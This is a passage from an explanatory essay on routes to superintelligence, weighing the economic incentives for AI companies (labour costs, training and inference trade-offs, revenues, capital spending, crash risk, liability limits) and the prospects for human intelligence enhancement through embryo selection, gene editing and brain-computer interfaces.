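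This doesn't contradict Eth and Davidson, who asked what would happen after machines had taken over all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop while people still do much of that research. Full automation would strengthen the link from capable AI to new algorithms, possibly enough to cross the threshold. But automation alone wouldn't establish Good's conclusion, because returns could still diminish or a bottleneck could interrupt the loop. Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee superintelligence either, since the elasticities can fall again and end the acceleration early.

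The uncertainty is partly due to missing data that AI companies could provide. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide their research budgets among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The forum post instead proposes controlled experiments on the returns to research. One reader replied that it would be more useful to study the real tasks that hold back automation, and to measure whether AI is getting better at learning from little data and at continuing to learn after training.

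## What economic incentives push towards smarter machines?

AI research is expensive whether people or machines do it, so progress will continue only while somebody expects to gain from paying for it. Good and Chalmers focused on what people could build and said little about who would pay. The usual answer is that companies would, because human work is worth an enormous amount of money and a company whose machines could do that work would collect part of it.

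### The wage bill

Wages are the largest cost in most economies. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a World Bank figure of $118 trillion for world output last year. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimates that workers receive a little over half of the world's income. This share includes employees' pay and the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their work, according to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026). World labour income is therefore roughly $60 trillion a year.

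An employer who pays $60,000 a year for work that a machine could do for $6,000 can save $54,000 by switching. If the machine's owner charges more than the machine costs to run, the owner and the employer share the saving. If machines did a tenth of the world's paid work at a tenth of its present cost, their owners would receive $600 billion a year and their customers would save $5.4 trillion. These numbers only illustrate the scale, because much paid work is physical, many workers earn too little to be worth replacing, and some jobs legally require a person.

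Each gain in ability lets machines do more work, and later gains can be worth more than earlier ones. A small business with one bookkeeper may save nothing from a machine that does 80% of the bookkeeping, because it still has to employ the bookkeeper for the rest. It saves the whole salary once the machine can do all the bookkeeping.

Even a small shift of income away from workers involves a lot of money. Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income* reports that workers' share fell by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, which the ILO valued at $2.4 trillion a year. This implies a world income of about $150 trillion, so the ILO evidently measures income differently from the World Bank. The ILO suggested in UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) that automation and AI could be contributing to the decline. Today's AI systems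 can't have caused much of a fall that began in 2004, but older automation may have.

Each employer has a reason to replace its workers with machines whatever other employers do, because it saves its entire payroll and loses only a tiny fraction of its customers. If every employer did this, people without wages couldn't buy much, but the economist Anton Korinek doubts that the economy as a whole would need human customers. He told the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business that an economy run by machines and for machines is possible. Machines consume electricity as people consume food, and he gave the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018 as an early sign of how many resources machines could draw in. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together now spend ten times that much on capital investment in a single quarter, though not all of it goes on server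 farms.

### One training run, many workers

A trained AI model is expensive to create but cheap to copy. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a training run, then runs enough copies to do the work of a million people. Training costs $1,000 per worker-equivalent, before running costs, and that falls to $10 if the copies do the work of 100 million people. Training human workers doesn't get cheaper in this way, because each new surgeon needs about as many years of training as the last. Investors can also own a model and whatever it earns, which they can't do with an enhanced person.

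Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, by Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), argues that copying gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of its model. It can also use the extra chips to train a better model, so that each chip running it produces more.

The size of the effect depends on how easily developers can trade computation spent on training for computation spent on running the model. They can, for instance, train a small model for longer until it matches a larger one that costs more to run. Let *T* be the computation for training and *I* the computation for running. If multiplying *T* by *x* lets developers divide *I* by *x*ᶜ and still get the same output, then output is proportional to

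*I* × *T*ᶜ

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling both kinds of computation quadruples output, compared with an increase of about 2.8 times if *c* is 0.5.

A company with many customers therefore has a reason to train better models. Suppose each of the million worker-equivalents in the example costs $5,000 a year to run, so the company spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running them. If *c* is 1, spending another $1 billion on training would halve the running costs and bring the total down from $6 billion to $4.5 billion. With only 100,000 worker-equivalents, the same extra spending would raise the total from $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion. The better model may also be able to do work that the old one couldn't, which would enlarge the market.

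The returns can't keep increasing forever. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the trade-off between training a model and running it usually holds over only a few powers of ten, and that any piece of output needs some minimum amount of computation. They describe an economy in which AI makes its own chips and growth accelerates without end, but they call this a toy model because its chips never wear out. Their basic argument also leaves out price changes. A company that quadrupled the supply of some kind of work would probably have to charge less for it.

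In practice, companies have to keep training new models, because a rival's better model can take an old model's customers within months. A company therefore has to recover its $1,000 per worker-equivalent quickly and then spend it again. Running the copies is also expensive. Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), so computing took about 59 cents of each dollar of revenue. Most software companies spend a much smaller share of revenue on serving their customers.

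### What AI companies earn and spend

AI companies often report a "run rate", which projects recent sales over a full year. The table gives the latest figures for the two largest developers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (company filing) | Close to $50 billion at the end of September (finance chief); about the same at the end of November (unnamed sources) |
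| Third-quarter revenue | $17 billion (company filing) | $10 billion (one unnamed source) |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | $901 billion, about half of it by the end of 2030 (company filing) | About $750 billion by the end of the decade (press report) |

Anthropic published its figures before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company has verified the data behind the run rate. If the data are right, the run rate grew about ninefold in ten months. The company put it at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026).

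Figures for OpenAI are less certain. The November run rate comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose article appears in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). One of them said the run rate was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gave a much higher figure for September, also from unnamed sources, but that figure is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's finance chief later said publicly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which has the quarterly figure, adds that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

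Anthropic's reported losses overstate how much it loses by running its business. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, three times its revenue, but Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) attributes a substantial part of this to changes in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that the cost of running the business exceeded revenue by only $567 million in the third quarter.

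Most of the money for data centres comes from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their October guidance for 2026 capital spending at $720 billion to $740 billion, close to their earlier plan of $725 billion. In the third quarter they spent 84% more than a year earlier. Bank of America estimates that spending could pass $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

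If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, $730 billion of spending has to bring in roughly $190 billion a year for five years, after covering electricity and other running costs. If the four companies spend the same amount every year, the required income reaches about $960 billion a year, which is about seven times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic but only 1.6% of world labour income. AI would not have to earn all of this, because the companies also make money from ordinary cloud computing, advertising and shopping. Even so, the calculation explains why investors who expect AI to replace a few per cent of human work think the spending is sensible, while those who expect a useful office tool think it is reckless.

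Epoch AI's *AI 2030* makes a similar argument. If AI companies' revenue keeps tripling every year, it will exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. The level of spending Epoch AI projects could be justified if AI automates significant tasks in the economy.

The spending itself also creates an incentive. Some of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for computing capacity even if the capacity goes unused. A company with such contracts needs products that use the capacity, and it loses money if it slows down.

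### Are the customers getting their money's worth?

Customers' spending shows what they hope AI will do for them, and the consulting firm McKinsey has surveyed people about what it has done so far. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 1,719 people in 97 countries answered McKinsey's online survey in May and June 2026. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organizations stayed at 22%.

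Only 37% of respondents said AI had affected their organization's earnings at all. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* (2026) reports that McKinsey describes this share as unchanged, although Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) gave 39% in the previous year's report. Either way, the share didn't rise during a year in which AI systems improved a great deal. Respondents estimated the effect themselves and answered before GPT-6 Astra came out, but that doesn't explain why a year of earlier improvements had so little effect.

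AI helps most with programming, but there too the gains shrink before they reach the customer. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Writing code is evidently only part of producing software that people want, because someone still has to decide what to make, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

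Businesses are adopting AI at a moderate pace. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cites US Census Bureau surveys in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That is quick for a business technology, but nearly four-fifths of firms still didn't use AI, and a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little.

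These results weaken the claim that AI is already replacing labour on a scale that would pay for the data centres. Their effect on the incentive to build smarter machines is harder to judge. If AI brings small returns because it can't yet do whole jobs, developers have a strong reason to build systems that can. If returns are small because firms are slow to reorganize or because people don't want more software, smarter machines won't help much, and investors will eventually notice.

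### Do markets demand superintelligence?

Employers can save on wages by using machines that do human work as well as people do. If machines could do every job that well, there would be no wages left to save. Any demand for still smarter machines would then have to come from tasks that humans can't do, or that smarter machines could do much better.

Many buyers have no use for such a machine. A company that processes invoices gains nothing from more intelligence once every invoice is right. OpenAI's recent sales also suggest that customers pay for usefulness. The people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal blamed the company's slowdown largely on the weak debut of GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi had found more intelligent but less useful.

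Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI will take the form of many separate services, each with a limited task, such as designing a part or translating a document. Buyers can test and replace such a service more easily than a single agent with broad goals. Drexler still thought the services could together become superintelligent, because he expected some of them to automate AI research and development. If he is right, markets could produce superhuman abilities even if nobody wants to buy a superhuman mind.

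In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict slower change. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to make factories more productive because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect businesses to adopt AI only as fast as people and institutions can change, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also think that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying, and that a growing share of human work will consist of directing and checking AI. The McKinsey and Census figures fit this view well.

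Some kinds of work reward being better than a competitor, no matter how good both already are. A bank's security system has to keep ahead of the attackers' systems. Traders, litigants and military planners also have to keep ahead of their opponents. Scientific research also has no obvious point at which more ability stops being useful, because a better researcher can attempt harder problems.

Competition gives AI companies a reason to improve their models even when customers want only competent ones. As chips and methods improve, any given level of ability costs less to reach, so more companies can offer it, and the price falls towards the cost of running the model. A company can charge more than that only while it has something its rivals lack. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47% in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026)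 connects this slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models had fallen behind rivals' in practical quality.

AI companies also use their own machines. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A prospectus is meant to sell shares, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the dangers in this one. But a company that misleads investors about its plans risks a lawsuit, so the prospectus is better evidence of those plans than an executive's remarks in an interview.

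The incentive to go beyond human ability therefore seems real but narrower than the incentive to replace labour. It comes mainly from research, contests between rivals and the AI companies themselves. Most buyers prefer reliable tools, but this does little to weaken the incentive, because a handful of companies decide what to train and can use the income from ordinary tools to pay for systems few customers have asked for. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also affect these companies less, since a laboratory can start using its own system as soon as it works. But investors have to believe that each gain will be worth its cost. If the next level of ability cost ten times as much and brought in only twice the revenue, they would probably not fund anything beyond competent automation.

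### Would a crash end the push?

Investors have become nervous about how much the companies are spending. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they were $45.2 billion short. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, adds that the four big spenders lost nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting their results. In the first nine months of 2026, their capital spending was $496.7 billion, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). To spend much more, they would have to borrow, issue shares or draw on savings.

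They have already begun to borrow. LaC News24 reports that these four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that analysts expect the valuations of AI companies to fall as unease about debt grows. Trouble at one company could also spread to others. OpenAI is a major customer of Oracle and Nvidia, and Anthropic warns that its partners might fail to raise the money for the chips it has contracted to use.

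Earlier crashes suggest that a fall in share prices would delay smarter machines without preventing them. The Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology shares, lost nearly 80% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and many internet companies failed. The internet kept growing, partly because telephone companies had laid far more cable than they needed, which later businesses could use cheaply. AI research lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. It recovered both times, though the second time took many years.

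A crash could hurt AI more than the dot-com crash hurt the internet, because chips become obsolete in a few years while cables last for decades. The length of the delay would depend on how fast spending grew afterwards. If a crash halved capital spending and growth then resumed at this year's rate of 77%, spending would return to its old level in about 15 months. At 20% a year, it would take nearly four years.

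The cause of the crash would matter more than its size. If companies had borrowed too much or built data centres too early, there would still be a wage bill to cut, and whoever bought the chips from bankrupt companies could try again at lower cost. If investors had instead learned that AI couldn't do enough valuable work, even after years of improvement, the incentive would have been smaller than they thought, and it would stay small until someone found a better method. Universities and governments would probably keep paying for some research, as they did after the earlier collapses, but on a much smaller scale than now.

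### When private gains exceed the public benefit

People can have a strong incentive to build a machine even if it leaves society worse off. Suppose a machine can do a $60,000 job for $55,000. The employer gains $5,000 by replacing the worker. If the worker finds another job that is just as productive, society also gains $5,000. If the worker's best alternative produces only $40,000 of value, society loses $15,000, but the employer has the same reason to go ahead. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call machines that displace people for little gain in productivity "so-so technologies". In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), they and Andrea Manera argued that the United States makes the problem worse by taxing labour more heavily than equipment and software.

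Accidents create a larger gap, because a company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. A company might expect $10 billion of profit from releasing a system with a one in a thousand chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, which is an expected damage of $20 billion. If the company is worth $1.4 trillion, about the valuation Anthropic sought when it sold shares, its owners would lose at most that much, which is an expected loss of $1.4 billion. On average, the owners would gain $8.6 billion, while society as a whole would lose $10 billion, counting only the profit and the damage.

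Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by the economist Steven Shavell. People who couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful, even if courts would hold them fully liable. Compulsory insurance can help with moderate accidents, but no insurer could cover $20 trillion, and no court could award damages for an accident that killed everyone.

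Private incentives can also be too weak. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. If the $10 billion of profit in the example were 2% of the total benefit, the release would be worth $500 billion to society, far more than the expected damage. Whether developers have too much incentive or too little therefore depends heavily on the probability of a disaster. Nobody can measure that probability well, and without regulation it is estimated by the company that profits from the release.

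## How far and how fast could human intelligence be enhanced?

Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence included brain-computer interfaces and biological improvement of the human intellect, so people might reach it without building an artificial mind. A few companies already sell a mild form of enhancement, ranking embryos by predicted intelligence. Methods that might bring much larger gains depend on biology that nobody has mastered. With genetic methods, the enhanced person also has to grow up, which no laboratory can speed up. A child conceived today will turn 25 in about 2052.

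### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilization (IVF), a clinic fertilizes several eggs outside the body and usually transfers one of the resulting embryos to the womb. Since the 1990s, clinics have been able to test embryos before transfer for single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis.

No single common gene has much effect on intelligence. Thousands of genetic variants each raise or lower it very slightly, and a polygenic score predicts it by adding up these small effects. Researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to estimate an effect *w* for each variant. If an embryo carries *x* copies of a variant (0, 1 or 2), its score is

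*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

and so on through as many as several million variants. A variant can improve the prediction without affecting the brain at all, provided that people usually inherit it together with one that does.

Embryos from the same parents have different scores because each inherits a random half of each parent's genes. If the parents pick the embryo with the highest score instead of a random one, then on average

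expected gain = (expected maximum of *n* draws) × (spread among siblings) × (accuracy of the score)

The first term is how far the best of *n* embryos is above the average embryo, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. The second term converts this to IQ points. It is less than 15, the standard deviation of IQ in the whole population, because siblings differ less than strangers do. The third term is the correlation between the score and the trait, which is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a useless one.

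Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated the maximum IQ gain from embryo selection. They assumed that common genetic variants account for half the variance in IQ (the square of the standard deviation), and that siblings show half as much of this variance as the population does. Selection can therefore act on a quarter of the total variance, which corresponds to half the standard deviation, or 7.5 points. With a genetic score that captured all of this variation, the best of two embryos would gain about 4 points (0.56 × 7.5), the best of ten 11.5 points, and the best of a thousand 24 points. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, because the more embryos already tested, the less likely the next one is to beat them all.

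### What the companies claim

In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Cell* that picking the best of five embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points, and the best of ten about 3. In September 2026 the founder of Nucleus Genomics, a New York company whose backers include Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, announced a model that "can optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026).

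The white paper's figure of 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who ignored the scores would get a random embryo, not the worst one, so they would gain only half as much by choosing the top embryo. The white paper itself puts the average gain at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about Shulman and Bostrom's paper, pointed out that their average gain of 11.5 points likewise corresponds to a gap of 23 points between the brightest and dimmest of ten siblings.

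The formula reproduces Nucleus's average. The company says its score accounts for 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, so its accuracy is the square root of 0.19, or about 0.44. Because this accuracy refers to all the differences between siblings and not only those due to common variants, the calculation should use the full spread of about 10.6 points. The gain for the best of ten is then 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.44, or about 7 points.

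| Embryos | Expected maximum (standard deviations) | Gain with a perfect score (Shulman and Bostrom's spread) | Gain with the accuracy Nucleus reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 11.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 15.0 points |

A rival company, Herasight, claimed gains of 6 to 9 points when it entered the market in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight also accused Nucleus of selling misleading and unreliable predictions. With a score as accurate as the one Nucleus describes, gains of that size would require choosing from about six to 24 embryos, and a typical IVF cycle produces about five.

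Better scores can't raise these numbers much. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62% of the genetic variance that comes from common variants. If that holds among siblings, a perfect score based on the same variants would raise the gain from ten embryos to only about 9 points (7.1/√0.62). *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis that mostly uses data from 2016 and 2017, arrived at the same ceiling of 9 points. Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 was therefore probably too high.

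### Criticism of the scores

Geneticists and doctors have made several objections. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites a 2022 study of siblings which implied that no score built from common variants could explain more than 14% of sibling differences in IQ. The scores available at the time explained 4.9%. Nucleus's 19% is above the implied maximum of 14%.

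Most of the conflict seems to come from a statistical adjustment. Nucleus checked its score against a reasoning test of 13 multiple-choice questions, which about 40,000 siblings had taken for the UK Biobank, a large British health study. People who take this test twice get somewhat different results, with a correlation of about 0.65, so Nucleus raised its figure to allow for the noise. Without the adjustment, Nucleus's score would explain roughly 0.65 × 19%, or 12%, which is below the ceiling. The adjustment is reasonable, since parents care about a child's ability, not luck on a short test. But correcting for noise doesn't show that the 13 questions measure the same thing as a full IQ test.

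The siblings in the study were also of European ancestry, and polygenic scores are much less accurate for other groups. Emily Merchant, a historian of science at UC Davis, notes that the leading score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans, 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour.

Another difficulty is that researchers calibrate the scores on adults who grew up half a century ago. In NDTV's *Want A Tall, Smart Child?*, researchers who evaluated embryo scores as they would any medical screening test say that genes may have different effects in a different environment. They expect a gain of perhaps a few IQ points, and warn that selecting for education might also raise the risk of bipolar disorder. Such side effects are less of a concern in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, because the variants that predict intelligence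 mostly go with better health, and parents can also consider the scores for diseases.

A week before Nucleus launched its new model, the US advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, recommended that the company stop implying in its advertisements that it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The ruling and the claimed gain can both be right, because selection could raise intelligence on average while often picking the wrong embryo. If the accuracy really is 0.44, the higher-scoring of any two embryos would turn out more intelligent only about 64% of the time.

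The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main US professional body for fertility doctors, says clinics shouldn't use embryo scores to select for traits such as intelligence. Its *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) calls the scores "nascent and unproven" even for predicting disease. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics also says clinics should not offer the scores yet, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *ACMG*. Neither body can stop a company from selling them. Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be, and that misleading advertisements have few consequences.

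IVF reduces the gain because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, leaving the parents to use the next best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses for two groups of real patients. Selecting from ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would in theory have gained about 3 points, but these patients would have gained 0.4 and 0.7 points. Scaled up to Nucleus's accuracy, those gains become roughly 1 and 1.6 points. Young, fertile couples would do better, but they have little reason to go through IVF.

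Even an average gain of 7 IQ points would change society slowly. It would make a child about four times as likely to have an IQ above 145, but IVF accounts for only 2% to 3% of births in the United States. If every child born through IVF gained 7 points and was otherwise typical, the number of Americans born each year who eventually exceeded 145 would rise by 6% to 10%. None of them would be more intelligent than the most intelligent people already alive. Shulman and Bostrom thought that embryo selection alone would have a significant but probably not drastic effect over 50 years.

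### Several generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger gains from iterated embryo selection, which Shulman had first described in 2009. It fits several generations of selective breeding into a few years. As *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes them, the steps are:

1. Test a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which would take six months or less.
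3. Cross the new sperm and eggs to make more embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough.

In iterated embryo selection, no child is born until the last round. If each round selected the best of ten embryos with Nucleus's accuracy, and each added as much as the first, five rounds would add about 35 points. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says that the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations and might be a path to superintelligence. *New Paper* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, suggested that it might be the only method besides brain emulation that could raise human intelligence enough to matter much to the development of AI.

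The real gain would probably shrink with each round. Selection uses up the variation it depends on, and a genetic score becomes less accurate as recombination separates the variants it measures from the ones that affect the brain. Crossing close relatives would also bring together harmful recessive genes. Shulman and Bostrom suggested starting with many donors or using some of the selection to remove those genes. Either way, the child would be less closely related to the people who raised it, which might put many parents off.

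The main obstacle is the second step, turning stem cells into eggs. Katsuhiko Hayashi and his colleagues in Japan have done this in mice, and the eggs produced healthy pups. In 2023 they made eggs from the cells of male mice, but only seven of the 630 embryos they transferred became live pups. Nobody has made a fully functional human egg from stem cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and fertilized 82 of them. About 9% developed for six days, all with abnormal chromosomes. That technique also uses up a donated egg for each egg it makes, so it wouldn't supply the large numbers that selection needs.

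Hayashi said in 2025 that his laboratory was about seven years from making viable human eggs. If he is right and five rounds of embryo selection take two and a half years, the first children could be born around 2035 and reach 25 around 2060. That schedule leaves no time for safety trials, which would have to check for errors that build up over several generations in a dish and might not show until adulthood. The project would also need regulatory approval and parents willing to go first.

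### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

The physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, argued in 2014 that human genes could in principle produce someone about 100 standard deviations more intelligent than average. Taken literally, that is an IQ of about 1,600.

Suppose intelligence depends on *N* genetic variants with equal effects, and each person has an even chance of carrying the better version of each one. The number of better versions a person carries then averages *N*/2, with a standard deviation of √*N*/2. Someone who had all *N* would be *N*/2 above the average, or √*N* standard deviations. With 10,000 variants, that is 100 standard deviations.

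This calculation assumes that effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. A variant that adds a fraction of a point in an ordinary brain may do nothing, or do harm, in a brain that already has thousands of similar changes. The calculation also assumes that the beneficial variants don't compete for energy, space in the skull or time to develop. Standard deviations measure how much people differ from one another, so a score of 100 standard deviations shows how improbable a genome is, but nobody knows what a person with that genome could do.

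Animal breeding provides some support for large gains. Between 1957 and 2005, breeders made meat chickens grow more than four times as heavy at the same age, far beyond the original range. But the birds also became prone to leg and heart problems, and the gains took decades of raising chickens and choosing among them. Breeders can weigh a chicken in seconds, but nobody can confirm a predicted increase in intelligence until the child is old enough to take a test. It seems reasonable to expect that genomes could produce intelligence above the present human range, but no evidence supports the number 100.

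### Rewriting the genome

Selection can only use variants that the parents or donors already have, but gene editing could add others. In the best-known method, CRISPR, a short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA, and the enzyme cuts the DNA there. The sequence changes when the cell repairs the cut. Newer versions can change a single letter without cutting both strands.

Editing a few places in an embryo's genome would hardly affect intelligence. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* multiplied three rough estimates to get an expected gain of 0.1 IQ points: about five edits that doctors could safely make, 0.2 points for each, and a 10% chance that each variant causes the difference. Even if researchers knew all the causal variants, five edits would add only one point, and a gain of 15 points would take 75 correct edits. Finding the causal variants matters much more for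 editing than for selection, because changing a variant that is merely inherited along with the causal one does nothing.

Scientists can already make thousands of edits in one cell. One experiment raised the record from about 60 to about 2,600. But those edits were at repeated copies of the same sequence, so a single guide RNA could find them all. Improving intelligence would require a different guide for nearly every site, and each cut risks deleting DNA or damaging a chromosome. An embryo can also end up with edits in only some of its cells, and testing a few cells won't reliably reveal this.

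*Embryo Editing* (2016), an early analysis of the method, now refers readers to later work by Visscher and colleagues. In *Nature* in 2025, they calculated that editing a fairly small number of variants could greatly reduce the risk of several common diseases, if researchers could do it safely. Some variants have large effects on disease, such as one that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Nobody has found a common variant that adds several points to IQ, so making someone much cleverer would take many more edits than protecting their health.

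Building a whole genome might eventually be easier than making thousands of edits. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* extrapolated the falling cost of making DNA and very loosely suggested that this could happen between 2030 and 2040. By 2025 an international group had made synthetic versions of all the chromosomes of yeast, but this took more than 15 years, and the human genome is about 250 times as long.

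### He Jiankui and the law

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5*, which HIV uses to enter cells, to protect the girls from infection. Some people have a natural deletion in this gene that gives them strong resistance, but the twins' edits didn't match it, and nobody had tested what the new changes would do. The edits were also medically unnecessary, because clinics already had a safe way to keep an HIV-positive father from infecting his child at conception. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison.

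The case shows that a small team can start a pregnancy with edited embryos using ordinary laboratory equipment, and that a government can punish those responsible. It provides no evidence that anyone can edit a complex trait. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. Britain's fertility law also forbids this, and every year since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it in clinical trials. When Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020, they found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing, a few with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it.

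The American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing can safely prevent inherited disease. Its investors include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Manhattan Genomics has similar aims. Both companies talk about preventing serious diseases, not raising intelligence. The same year, several scientific and industry bodies in gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. If companies show that the method is safe for one disease, the next company will find it easier to seek permission for other uses, but the number of edits needed to raise intelligence would still be a problem.

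### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons and turns it into commands for a machine, or stimulates neurons to send information to the brain. Adults could use one, so it could in principle enhance people much sooner than genetic methods, which require waiting for a new generation.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, uses a robot to sew threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. Software learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements, so a paralysed person can move a cursor by trying to move a hand. The first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received the implant in January 2024, and two years later the company reported 21 people in its trials. Most of the threads in Arbaugh's brain slipped out of place within weeks, but engineers restored the lost performance by improving the software.

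Other groups have made more progress with speech. In 2023 Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, getting about a quarter of the words wrong when using a large vocabulary. A year later Card and colleagues reached about 97% accuracy with another patient, at roughly half that speed. People normally talk at about 160 words a minute. Synchron, a competitor of Neuralink, avoids opening the skull by threading its electrodes through a blood vessel, but gets a coarser signal.

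All of these devices restore a function that the patient has lost. This greatly helps someone who can't move or speak, but it only brings them closer to normal ability. Arbaugh controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second, a record at the time for such an implant, but some of Neuralink's engineers did better with a mouse. A healthy person would therefore have gone through brain surgery and had slightly worse control than with a mouse.

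Faster interfaces may not make people think faster. In 2024, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimated that people typing, playing video games or solving puzzles process only about 10 bits per second, though their senses take in about a billion. If they are right, the slow step is the thinking between sensing and acting. Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the eyes already deliver information to the brain faster than anyone can use it, so a person with a screen gets most of the benefits of an implanted internet connection without risking infection from surgery.

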